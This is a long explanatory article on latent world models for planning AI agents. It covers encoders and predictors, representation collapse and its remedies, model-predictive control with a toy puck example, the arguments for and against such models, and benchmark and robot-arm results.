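# Latent world models as a basis for robust, transferable and transparent reasoning in AI agents

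## What a latent world model is and how an agent plans with one

A latent world model is a machine-learning system that compresses what an agent observes into a short list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change when the agent acts. The agent can use the model to compare the predicted results of different courses of action before choosing one. In most of the research, the agent is a robot arm, a simulated body or a video game character, and it observes through camera images.

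Control engineers worked on planning with predictions in the 1960s and 1970s, mostly using hand-built equations or simulators, as *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Newer systems learn the predictive model from raw data. PlaNet, an early example introduced in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018), learned from images how its surroundings behave and planned in a compact latent space. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) compresses each colour image of 224 by 224 pixels from 150,528 numbers to 192.

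### The environment, the encoder and the predictor

The agent never sees the true state $s$ of its environment, only an observation $x = g(s)$, typically an image. When the agent takes an action $a$, the state changes to $s' = f(s, a)$.

For example, the state of a puck on a frictionless line is its position $p$ and velocity $v$. An action is a push $a$, and at each time step $v' = v + a$ and $p' = p + v'$. The observation is a photograph of the line.

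A latent world model has two parts:

$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}(x_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t)$$

The encoder network turns an observation into a latent state $z$. The predictor network takes a latent state and an action and outputs a prediction $\hat{z}$ of the next latent state. Feeding each prediction back into the predictor produces a rollout, which is a forecast several steps long made without new observations. Errors in each prediction carry over into the next, so long rollouts drift from the true states.

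An encoder that receives only one photograph cannot detect the puck's speed. A puck resting at position 1 and a puck passing position 1 at speed 1 look the same in the photograph, so the encoder must return the same $z$ for both. With no push, the first puck stays at 1 and the second moves to 2, so no predictor can be right about both from the same $z$. If the two cases are equally common in the training data and the latent state is simply the position, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is 1.5, which is wrong for both pucks.

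Two consecutive photographs are enough to calculate velocity, because $v_t = p_t - p_{t-1}$, so designers give their models some history. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) gives a general definition of the latent state as a function of all past observations and actions. Other systems, such as the world model in *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024), encode each image separately and give the predictor the last few latent states. On Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target pose, DINO-WM's success rate rose from 0.76 with one past image to 0.88 with two and 0.92 with three. Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to the longer history capturing velocity, acceleration and momentum.

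In such a design, the single latent state can contain almost no information about velocity. Maes and colleagues trained a linear probe, a small model that predicts a chosen quantity from a frozen latent state, to recover a robot arm's joint velocity from LeWorldModel's latent states. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.10 with the true velocities, compared with 0.76 in the same test on DINO-WM's features. The DINO-WM result does not refute the puck argument, because an arm's speed may correlate with its pose in recorded behaviour, and a probe can use that correlation.

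Kim also restricts the term to models whose latent state summarises something about the world beyond the current observation, changes over time in a way that constrains what comes next, and reflects the consequences of the agent's actions. A video generator that only continues a clip fails the last condition, but one that takes a steering command and produces the frames that would follow can meet it. By the same criteria, a language model's hidden computation counts if it tracks how an external world would respond to an action, but not if it works through an algebra problem.

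### Training, collapse and the remedies

Researchers often train these models on recordings of images and actions. The behaviour policy, meaning the rule or agent whose actions produced the recordings, need not have been good at any task; Maes and colleagues ask only that its data cover the environment's dynamics well enough. The basic training loss compares the predicted latent state with the encoding of the image that actually came next:

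$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \lVert \mathrm{pred}(\mathrm{enc}(x_t), a_t) - \mathrm{enc}(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

A model that learns by predicting representations in this way, with no attempt to predict pixels, is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

This loss has a trivial solution because its target, $\mathrm{enc}(x_{t+1})$, is also an output of the network being trained. If the encoder returns the same constant $c$ for every image and the predictor returns $c$ for every action, the loss is zero, but the latent states contain no information about the images. An agent planning with such a model has no grounds for preferring one push to another, because every outcome is at distance zero from every goal. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, call this complete collapse and distinguish it from dimensional collapse, in which the latent states vary but occupy only a low-dimensional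 part of the latent space.

Earlier work countered collapse with training tricks. One is the stop-gradient, which treats the target as a constant during each weight update. Another computes the target with a slowly moving average of the encoder. Balestriero and LeCun compare designing such safeguards to a game of Whac-A-Mole. Four broader remedies matter here, and each affects the contents of the latent state differently.

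**Reconstruction.** DreamerV3, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), adds a decoder, a network that redraws the image from the latent state. If the encoder gave every image the same latent state, the decoder could not redraw different images from it. The full loss combines a prediction loss, which covers the image, the reward and whether the episode continues, with two others. The dynamics loss pulls the predictor's forecast towards the encoder's output, and the representation loss, at a tenth of the weight, pulls the encoder's output towards the forecast. Hafner and colleagues switch off each of these two losses whenever it falls below one nat (about 1.44 bits), so that training does not favour latent states that are easy to predict because they hold too little information.

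Reconstruction trains the latent state to keep whatever is visible in the image. *MuDreamer* (2024) describes this design as requiring all information about the observations to pass through the model's hidden state. For the puck, that includes the grain of the table as well as the puck's position. Kim considers this a liability when a model uses its limited capacity on details that are irrelevant to action. But when Hafner and colleagues blocked different training signals from shaping Dreamer's latent state, they found that performance depended mostly on reconstruction, and much less on reward and value.

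**Reward and value prediction.** Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) drop the decoder in *TD-MPC2*, arguing that raw observations are hard to predict over long horizons and that predicting them well does not necessarily lead to good control. TD-MPC2 keeps the latent prediction loss, with a stop-gradient on the target, and also trains the latent state to predict the immediate reward and the value, which is the discounted sum of future rewards. A constant latent state cannot predict rewards that differ from one situation to the next.

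This trains the latent state to encode whatever affects reward and allows it to omit the rest. If reward depends only on where the puck ends up, $z$ can omit the puck's colour without increasing those two losses. It would then lack the information needed for a later task of sorting pucks by colour. Zhou and colleagues object to reward prediction because it ties the world model to its training tasks.

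DINO-WM uses a frozen encoder from DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on a large collection of general images, and trains only the predictor. Because the encoder never changes, the prediction targets cannot collapse to a constant during training. Its pretraining also determines what information the latent state $z$ keeps. DINOv2's features carry much about the layout of a scene and the objects in it, but if they omit something the task needs, training on more robot data cannot add it to the encoding. The latent state is also large, with 196 patches per image and 384 numbers per patch, or 75,264 numbers in all.

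**A Gaussian constraint.** LeJEPA and LeWorldModel train the encoder from scratch and add one penalty, called SIGReg:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

Here $Z$ is a batch of latent states and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty (0.1 in LeWorldModel). To compute it, the training program draws random directions in the latent space, 1,024 of them in LeWorldModel, projects the batch onto each direction, measures how far the resulting spread of values departs from a standard bell curve, and averages the mismatches. A constant encoder produces a spike in place of a bell curve and pays heavily. The justification is the Cramér–Wold theorem: if every one-dimensional projection of a distribution matches that of a round Gaussian cloud, the distribution is that cloud. (Whether the constraint also helps a model recover the world's true variables is a matter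 for proofs, which come later.)

The penalty pushes latent states to differ from one another in every direction. It has no say in which differences they record.

Even the spreading is weaker in practice than the theorem suggests. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, built batches of 256 latent states with 64 dimensions, confined them to a smaller subspace, and adjusted them to minimize the penalty. The statistical test inside SIGReg accepted every batch confined to 48 dimensions, and 90% of those confined to 32, as a full 64-dimensional Gaussian. Increasing the batch size to 1,024 allowed the test to detect the 48-dimensional case, but drawing more random directions did not help. Their analysis also finds that the test is weaker in higher dimensions, a concern for LeWorldModel, which uses 192 dimensions and batches of 128. The constraint is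 therefore much more reliable at preventing complete collapse than dimensional collapse.

Latent states can also be well spread out and still omit the object the agent controls. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, trained LeWorldModel on a scene with two balls. A white ball bounces around by itself, and a red ball moves only when the agent pushes it. Distances between latent states correlated at 0.40 with how far the white ball had moved and at −0.0008 with how far the red one had. Zhu and colleagues call such an encoder lazy, as opposed to collapsed. They fix it by adding supervision during training, when a small extra network has to recover features of the objects' positions from the latent state.

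Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AVL-JEPA* why the penalty cannot detect this. SIGReg and similar penalties depend only on the overall distribution of latent states, not on which action led to which change, so an encoder that records only the scenery satisfies them if the scenery is varied enough. Qiao and colleagues add a loss that trains a small network to infer the agent's action from the change in latent state. This addresses the problem more directly than a better Gaussian test would, because a test of overall shape doesn't measure the effects of actions.

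### Planning with model-predictive control

Once the model exists, the agent can plan with it. In DINO-WM and LeWorldModel a person specifies the goal as an image $x_g$. The encoder turns it into a latent state $z_g$, and the cost of a plan is the squared distance between that and the last state of the plan's rollout:

$$C = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2$$

where $H$ is the planning horizon, the number of predictions in the rollout. Model-predictive control (MPC) searches for a low-cost sequence of actions, executes the start of it, and then plans again from what the agent sees next. Both systems search with the cross-entropy method, which goes as follows.

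1. Encode the current observation and the goal image.
2. Draw a batch of random action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. LeWorldModel draws 300.
3. Roll out every sequence through the predictor and compute its cost.
4. Keep the cheapest sequences, the "elites" (30 of the 300), and reset the centre and the spread of the distribution to theirs.
5. Draw a new batch from the updated distribution and repeat. LeWorldModel runs up to 30 rounds on Push-T and 10 on its other tasks.
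6. Execute the first action or actions of the resulting plan, observe, and return to step 1.

With LeWorldModel's horizon of five predictions, one Push-T plan can take 45,000 calls to the predictor. The method isn't guaranteed to find the best plan, and it works poorly when the agent has to set many actions at once.

Now return to the puck, at position 0 and at rest, with the goal "at position 1, at rest". Suppose the encoder receives two successive photographs and has learned the ideal latent state, $z = (p, v)$, so that the goal is $(1, 0)$. Two candidate plans compare like this:

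| Pushes | After the first push | After the second push | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | position 1, velocity 1 | position 2, velocity 1 | 1² + 1² = 2 |
| (1, −1) | position 1, velocity 1 | position 1, velocity 0 | 0 |

The first plan sends the puck past the goal, and the second brakes in time. One round of the cross-entropy method on a toy batch shows how the search improves its plans. Suppose the batch is (1, 0), (0, 0), (0.5, −0.5) and (1, −0.5), with costs 2, 1, 0.25 and 0.5. The elites are the two plans with the lowest costs, (0.5, −0.5) and (1, −0.5). Their average, (0.75, −0.5), becomes the new centre of the distribution. It costs 0.0625, less than any plan in the batch, and the centre is moving towards (1, −1).

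Replanning helps when the world behaves differently from the model. Suppose friction leaves the puck at position 0.9 with velocity 0.9 after the first push, and the line is frictionless from there on. The old plan's next push, −1, would move it to 0.8 and leave it drifting backwards. A new two-step search from the observed state finds the pushes (−0.8, −0.1), which bring the puck to rest at position 1.

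The result depends on what the latent distance measures. If the encoder encoded single photographs, the cost would compare only positions, and the pushes (0, 1) would also have zero cost even though they leave the puck moving through the goal at speed 1. DINO-WM and LeWorldModel both encode the goal from one image, so neither can use its cost to specify that an object should be at rest, no matter how much history the predictor receives.

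A latent state can store the velocity and still give it almost no weight in the planning cost. Let $z = (p, 0.01v)$. Multiplying the second component by 100 recovers the velocity, yet ending at speed 1 adds only 0.0001 to the cost. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and Zhong, 2026) describes the same fault in trained models: task information can be easy to decode yet barely affect the distance. In *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026), LeWorldModel and two other methods all prevented collapse but placed tipped cups among upright ones in the latent space, so minimising distance there does little to keep a cup upright.

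The main alternative to searching at decision time is to train a policy, a network that maps states directly to actions, inside the model. DreamerV3 does this with an actor network that picks actions and a critic network that estimates the reward still to come, both of which learn from imagined rollouts up to 16 steps long. When the agent acts in the environment, it samples from the actor and does not look ahead. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this "background planning" because the agent uses the model during training.

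For the puck, such a policy might amount to the rule $a = 1 - p - v$. From the starting state, the rule gives a push of 1, then −1, and it also handles the friction example, without any search. But the 1 in the formula is the goal position, so if the goal moves to 3, the rule is wrong until the policy is retrained, whereas an MPC planner only needs a new $z_g$. The planner also produces a list of intended actions with their predicted results, which a person could in principle check before the agent moves, while the trained policy outputs only an action.

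TD-MPC2 combines the approaches. It searches at every step and executes only the first action, but a learned policy suggests some of the candidate sequences, and a learned value function estimates the reward beyond the end of the rollout. This lets it plan for later rewards than plain MPC can, but its choices also depend partly on a learned score for the task.

### Three hopes and how to test them

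*Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes much of the ambition behind this research, which is that an agent with a reusable world model could plan in novel situations without further training and carry its knowledge from task to task. Many people also claim that the model would let them see what the agent is doing and why. Each of these three claims needs to be defined precisely enough that an experiment could contradict it.

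An agent is *robust* to a particular change in conditions if it still reaches its goals about as often after the change, without any changes to its encoder or predictor. Researchers have to specify the change, and the test platform that accompanies *stable-worldmodel* lets them alter appearance, geometry and physics separately. Repainting the puck doesn't affect its motion, so the encoder only has to return the same latent state as before. Adding friction does affect the motion, so a predictor that has learned $v' = v + a$ perfectly is now wrong, and the agent must rely on replanning or on a model that infers the friction from recent history.

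A trained model is *transferable* if it works for new goals, tasks or environments. Stopping the puck at position 3 is a goal shift, because the goal is new but the physics is unchanged. Reaching position 1 with the least total pushing is a new task, because the planner now minimizes a different quantity. A line with a second puck is a new environment. The test in each case is whether the model succeeds without retraining or, if it doesn't, how much less new data it needs than a model trained from scratch.

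A model is *transparent* if people can read the state, the plan and the reason for the action. A probe should recover position and velocity from $z$, and a person who decodes the rollout should be able to say where the agent plans to move the puck. Testing the reason requires an intervention on $z$. If the action follows the rule $a = 1 - p - v$, raising the velocity recorded in $z$ by 0.5 should lower the push by 0.5. If the push stays the same, the agent does not use the velocity that the probe reads.

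Success on one of these does not guarantee success on the others. Replacing the puck's latent state $(p, v)$ with $(p + v,\ p - v)$ exactly doubles every plan's cost, so the ranking of plans and the agent's behaviour stay the same. But neither number is now a position or a velocity, so a person would have to convert them to read the puck's state. The original $(p, v)$ needs no conversion, but a planner using it will still go wrong on a line with friction.

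## The case for reasoning on compact learned predictions

The best-known advocate of latent world models is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist. He set out the argument in 2022 and has since left Meta to start AMI, which builds world models and has reportedly raised $1 billion in seed funding (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In September 2026, Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice-president of world models, described the company as being in a "research and building phase" (ClawBeat, 2026, *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets*). AMI has disclosed little so far, so most of the experiments below come from Meta, and LeCun is a co-author of two of the three main papers. A theorem from Google DeepMind gives the case some support from outside that group.

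### LeCun's argument

A teenager who has never driven can learn in about 20 hours, whereas the driving systems of 2022 needed millions or billions of labelled examples and millions of simulated trials. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) starts from this comparison. LeCun argues that the teenager already has a model of how the world works, acquired mostly by watching it. Someone who has never driven on snow knows that it is slippery and can slow down before skidding. Dina reports that LeCun made a similar point in July 2026, saying that a small child learns more about the world by looking at it than even the largest chatbots learn from the internet's text.

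A driver has to anticipate the movements of nearby cars but doesn't need to know the positions of individual leaves on roadside trees, which nobody could predict anyway. A model that predicts pixels has to predict every leaf, and its training loss penalises each mistake. A JEPA predicts an encoding of the next image, so its encoder can leave out the leaves and the predictor doesn't have to predict them. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) make the same argument by contrasting blades of grass with the path of a moving object.

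Planning then takes little extra work. The goal enters only through the planner's cost function, so one model can serve any goal that can be written as a cost function, including goals nobody had in mind during training. In the 2022 design, a fixed part of the cost function also penalises breaches of hard-coded behavioural constraints. LeCun, quoted by Jiang (2026) in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, doubts that a system without this kind of foresight counts as an agent.

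LeCun proposes a hierarchy of such models for long plans. A model of a cook's hand movements can be accurate only over short periods, but one that works at the level of "a cook is making crêpes" can predict the mixing, the frying and the flip. An agent could plan at the upper level first and use the result as subgoals for the level below. *H-JEPA* (2026) trains such a hierarchy end to end for visual planning.

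The argument works best where the unpredictable details are also irrelevant, such as the movement of leaves. But some unpredictable details matter, such as whether a car approaching a junction will stop, and an encoder that dropped everything hard to predict would drop those too. LeCun's design has two safeguards. Training should make each encoding as informative as possible about its input as well as easy to predict, although these two goals conflict. The predictor can also receive an extra variable that represents whatever the current state doesn't determine. Changing its value produces different predictions, for instance one in which the car stops and one in which it doesn't.

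The systems with the main robot results lack this variable. V-JEPA 2's robot model and its successor, described in *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), each output a single prediction and learn by minimising absolute error. If nine cars in ten stop at the junction, the prediction with the lowest average absolute error is that the car stops, so a planner using it never considers that the car might not stop. *VJEPA* (2026), which is not one of Meta's V-JEPA models, proposes a predictor that outputs a probability distribution over future latent states. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) found support for this approach only in theory and toy experiments.

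Jiang also reports a more basic doubt from Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. She says researchers do not yet know what a world model has to capture, or whether an internal representation of physical reality would produce generalisable intelligence.

### A theorem about capable agents

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) proved in *General agents need world models* that an agent that does well enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, even if its designers never built one in. This counts against the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that an agent could behave intelligently without representing the world, because the world is its own best model. The title of the revised paper, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), describes the result more exactly.

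The proof makes these assumptions about the environment and the agent:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions.
- Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
- The probabilities of moving between states never change.
- The agent sees the full state, and its policy is deterministic: the same history and goal always produce the same action.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent can have any training or architecture, provided that its chance of success on every goal up to depth $n$ is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best chance any agent could have, where the failure rate $\delta$ measures its competence.

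Write $P_{ss'}(a)$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ for the estimate that someone can extract from the agent's policy. For $n > 1$ the theorem guarantees

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1-P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The error limit shrinks as the agent fails less or handles deeper goals. For an outcome with probability 0.5 and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the limit is 0.25 at depth 10, 0.075 at depth 100 and 0.024 at depth 1,000. Depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with $\delta = 0.9$, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, has a limit of 0.071 at depth 1,000. When $\delta$ is small and $n$ is large, the error shrinks faster than this limit does, in proportion to $\delta/\sqrt{n}$ plus a term in $1/n$.

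The proof gives the extraction procedure, which treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose a worn lever opens a door with probability 0.7, and the experimenter wants to learn this number from the agent alone.

1. Give the agent an either-or goal. It must return to the lever and pull it ten times, and it succeeds if it commits to the right one of two outcomes: the door opens at most $r$ times, or it opens more than $r$ times.
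2. Note which outcome its action commits it to.
3. Raise $r$ from 0 to 10 and find the point at which the agent switches from "more than $r$" to "at most $r$".

At $r = 6$, "more than 6" has a 65% chance, so a perfect agent chooses it. At $r = 7$, "at most 7" has a 62% chance, so the agent switches. Switching at 7 implies that the lever works with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. A hundred pulls would narrow that range roughly tenfold, which explains the $1/n$ term. A less competent agent gives a less precise estimate. With $\delta = 0.4$, it could still choose "more than 7" at $r = 7$, because that outcome's 38% chance is just over 0.6 times 62%. It could therefore switch at either 7 or 8. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model.

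Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the extraction procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents violated the theorem's main assumption, because they failed completely on some goals at every depth. The extracted model's average error was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth $n$. So average competence may be enough to recover an accurate model in practice, at least in small environments.

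The result does not cover agents whose goals all concern the very next state. Richens and colleagues also proved that the policy of such an agent, even an optimal one, reveals nothing about the transition probabilities, because the agent only needs to know which action is best for each goal.

The theorem supports LeCun's case less than the paper's title might suggest. The extracted model is a table with one entry for each combination of state, action and next state, or 2,000 entries in the 20-state test. The proof sets no limit on how much space the agent uses to store that information, so it gives no reason to expect a compact latent state. It gives no reason to expect an explicit predictor either, because the experimenter recovers the model by posing goals to the policy, and Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent plans with it. The procedure also starts from a list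 of states that the experimenter already has, so it cannot show that a person could read the agent's own internal representation.

They argue that if an agent has to learn a model anyway, designers may as well build one explicitly and gain the benefits for planning and interpretability. One could equally conclude that a policy trained on enough goals learns its model without any special architecture.

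The guarantee also applies only to the environment in which the agent is competent, and even there it is weak for rare events. With $\delta = 0.1$ and depth 100, the error limit for an accident with probability 0.01 is 0.015, so the agent could treat the accident as impossible and still be within the limit.

If the environment changes, the agent may need knowledge that it never had to acquire. For example, the pressure in a tank might drive the needle of a gauge. While the two move together, an agent can reach every goal using their joint probabilities, without knowing which one drives the other. It needs that knowledge once somebody jams the needle. Richens and colleagues use an abstract version of this example to show that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. The theorem is about what this reference calls goal shift. It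 also assumes that the agent sees everything, which no robot with a camera does, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result toward partially observed environments.

### Evidence from impossible events

Developmental psychologists test what infants know about objects by showing them two similar scenes, one of them impossible, and measuring whether they look longer at the impossible one. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of test to V-JEPA, Meta's first video JEPA. In a typical pair, a ball rolls behind a screen and reappears in one scene but not in the other.

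V-JEPA learned from ordinary videos by predicting the encodings of hidden regions. The test used pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, and the model received no training on them. For each video, it encoded the first frames and predicted the encodings of the next ones. The distance between the predicted and actual encodings served as a surprise score. The model got a pair right if the impossible video had the higher score, so guessing would give 50%.

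V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Garrido and colleagues compared it with VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and with two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three scored only slightly higher than networks with random weights. Even a version of V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of unique video scored above chance, as did another with 115 million parameters.

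This is good evidence that predicting encodings can teach a network regularities about objects without anyone programming them in. The comparison with rival designs is weaker evidence. VideoMAEv2 differs from V-JEPA in its training data as well as in predicting pixels rather than encodings. Garrido and colleagues asked the language models which video was impossible, because these models output text and have no surprise score. Both language models date from 2024, so their results are a poor guide to current systems. The researchers themselves warn against concluding that pixel predictors or language models cannot learn intuitive physics.

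The breakdown by type of event matters more for robotics. Garrido and colleagues trained five copies of a smaller V-JEPA and compared them with 20 untrained networks:

| Benchmark and property | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| IntPhys, objects persist when hidden | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| GRASP, unsupported objects fall | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| GRASP, gravity | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| GRASP, inertia | 62.0% | 54.3% |

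The untrained networks' score of 58.4% shows that some pairs can be told apart by low-level visual differences. V-JEPA had no significant advantage on GRASP's tests of collision, solidity (objects cannot pass through each other) or constant colour, or on InfLevel's tests of gravity and solidity. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the model's low frame rate is the main cause. These results matter for robotics because a robot arm has to deal with collision and solidity whenever it touches something.

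A predictor can also pass the test without being accurate enough for planning. Suppose the puck from the previous section slides behind a screen at speed 1, and a predictor wrongly expects it to emerge at speed 2. The predictor would still pass, because an empty line would probably be further from its prediction than a puck in a slightly wrong place. But plans based on its predictions would be poor because its speeds are wrong. V-JEPA's predictor also takes no actions as input, so it cannot be used to compare one push with another. A high score is evidence of useful predictive features, which a planner could build on, but it does not establish that a model has the right dynamics.

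### Evidence from robots

Assran and colleagues trained a model to predict the effects of a robot's actions. They first trained an encoder of about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. Then they froze it and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor, called V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a public collection in which people remotely operate a Franka robot arm. The recordings included failures as well as successes, and the model received no rewards or task descriptions. The hope is that models can learn most of what they need to know about the world from readily available video and need robot data only to learn what actions do.

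The latent state here is compact only in a loose sense. Each image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, and its encoding contains 360,448, so any gain in efficiency has to come from the encoder ignoring unpredictable detail.

Assran and colleagues ran the model on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid, without collecting any data there. A person supplied the goal as an image, and the agent planned by MPC as described earlier. Their main comparison was with Octo, a policy that maps images directly to actions. Octo had learned from more than a million robot trajectories, and they then trained it further on all of Droid. The success rates below are averages across the two laboratories, with ten trials per task in each laboratory.

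| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

With 20 trials, an observed rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate of about 56% to 94%. The gap on picking and placing is still too large to be due to chance, but the gap on moving a box could be.

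The researchers also planned with Cosmos, a video generator they had adapted to robot actions using Droid. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action and never completed a pick-and-place task. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds, although it considered ten times as many candidate actions per round, and completed the task in 80% of trials with a cup and 50% with a box. This comparison is the most direct support for LeCun's preference for predicting latents over pixels when planning time is limited. It covers only two systems, though, and faster hardware or a better generator could narrow the gap.

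The set-up made the task easier than "planning in a new environment" suggests. In the comparison with Cosmos, each plan was one action long, so planning did not require chaining predictions. For picking and placing, a person did the long-range planning by supplying two intermediate images, of the object in the gripper and then near its destination, as well as the final one. The agent switched from one image to the next on a fixed schedule.

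A short plan can also succeed with inaccurate dynamics. In one reaching task, the correct action was a movement of 0.1 along one axis, but the model's cost was lowest at about 0.05. An arm that moves half the required distance in the right direction will still reach the target if the agent observes the arm's new position and replans, just as replanning corrected for unexpected friction on the puck. The 100% success rate on reaching therefore shows that the model predicts directions correctly, but it gives little information about how well the model predicts distances.

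The model was also sensitive to the camera's position. It has to infer from the image which way each movement command points, which it cannot do reliably when the robot's base is out of view. Assran and colleagues manually tried different camera positions until one worked for all their experiments. This would not have been necessary if the model had recovered the arm's position in space independently of the viewpoint. The encoder also processes each frame separately, and *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) proves that no encoder can capture instantaneous velocity in a single-frame prediction target. Features can therefore be good enough for grasping a cup without capturing the full state.

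The newer RoboJEPA works without the intermediate images. Zholus and colleagues trained predictors of up to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. The recordings included 6,692 hours with actions, about a hundred times as much as V-JEPA 2-AC had. On a real Franka arm, with one image of the final state as the goal, the largest model grasped objects in 67% of trials, lifted them in 50% and completed pick-and-place in 27%. Two policies that take text instructions, π0-FAST and π0.5, achieved 40% and 53% on pick-and-place but no more than 22% on the other tasks. Zholus and colleagues present these figures only as context because the goals and training differ. They suspect that the policies struggled with lifting because the word "lift" is rare in Droid, a problem that an agent with image goals doesn't have.

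The 27% is far below V-JEPA 2-AC's results on picking and placing, despite a much larger predictor and far more data. The experiments differ in other ways, so the drop doesn't precisely measure the effect of the intermediate images, but it suggests that V-JEPA 2-AC relied heavily on them.

In simulated tests, Zholus and colleagues placed a kitchen appliance between a robot arm and its target, so that moving straight towards the goal image would fail. Predictors trained on rollouts of only two steps did poorly, and larger ones often did worse than smaller ones. With training on ten-step rollouts, performance rose steadily with training compute. Pushing an object took even more compute. No model moved the object towards its target until training reached about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, a hundred times what simple reaching required.

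They also found that prediction error follows a regular curve,

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\alpha - \gamma \ln C}$$

where $C$ is training compute, $L$ is the average error over nine chained predictions, $E$ is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, and $A$, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are fitted constants. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion models to within about 0.001. That makes progress easier to plan, since lower error also went with better control in simulation. But the largest models are already close to the fitted floor of about 0.2 on real-robot recordings, so extra compute with the same data and training method would bring little. Longer practice rollouts lowered the floor, which means that at least part of it was due to the training method and not to the world's randomness.

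Zholus and colleagues call their test recordings out of distribution because the scenes are new, but the types of robot appear in the training data and obey the same physics. V-JEPA 2-AC's two new laboratories were a similar test, with unfamiliar rooms and objects but a familiar arm. Success there supports the claim that latent predictions still work in new surroundings. Neither robot experiment included a change like the one in LeCun's example of driving on snow, where the car responds differently to the brakes.

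## The rival views: shortcuts, generative models, explicit symbols and language models

The robot tests described so far kept the physics the same, so they cannot distinguish a model that has learned how objects move from one that has learned rules of thumb that work for familiar arms and tables. Some critics think training on prediction mostly teaches such rules of thumb. Others share LeCun's aim but would tie the latent state to images, or replace it with written variables and rules. General language models have also recently succeeded at controlling robots, which raises doubts about whether a separate world model is needed at all.

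### Accurate predictions from the wrong rules

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, on Manhattan taxi rides written as sequences of turns. The models could produce valid routes between places that were not paired in the training data. To test whether the models had learned the street map, the researchers compared different routes to the same junction. A model with a coherent map should allow the same onward journeys after each route. One model, trained on random walks through the city, scored 100% on this test when the researchers checked only the next turn, but 50% when they checked longer continuations.

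The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of the models' chosen turns with other legal ones. A driver with a map would have found another way, but models trained on direct routes often then produced impossible journeys.

A similar test used the board game Othello. A model trained on synthetic games kept playing almost perfectly after forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. This suggests that the training data was partly at fault, since strong players avoid bad positions and their games therefore contain few examples of what happens there. Supporters of latent world models can accept this point, because they already ask for recordings that cover the environment's dynamics well.

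Data coverage is a less convincing excuse for the results on planetary orbits. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. On new solar systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits well in the 17th century, by treating them as ellipses. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explains the ellipses and applies to much else:

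$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies and $r$ is the distance between them.

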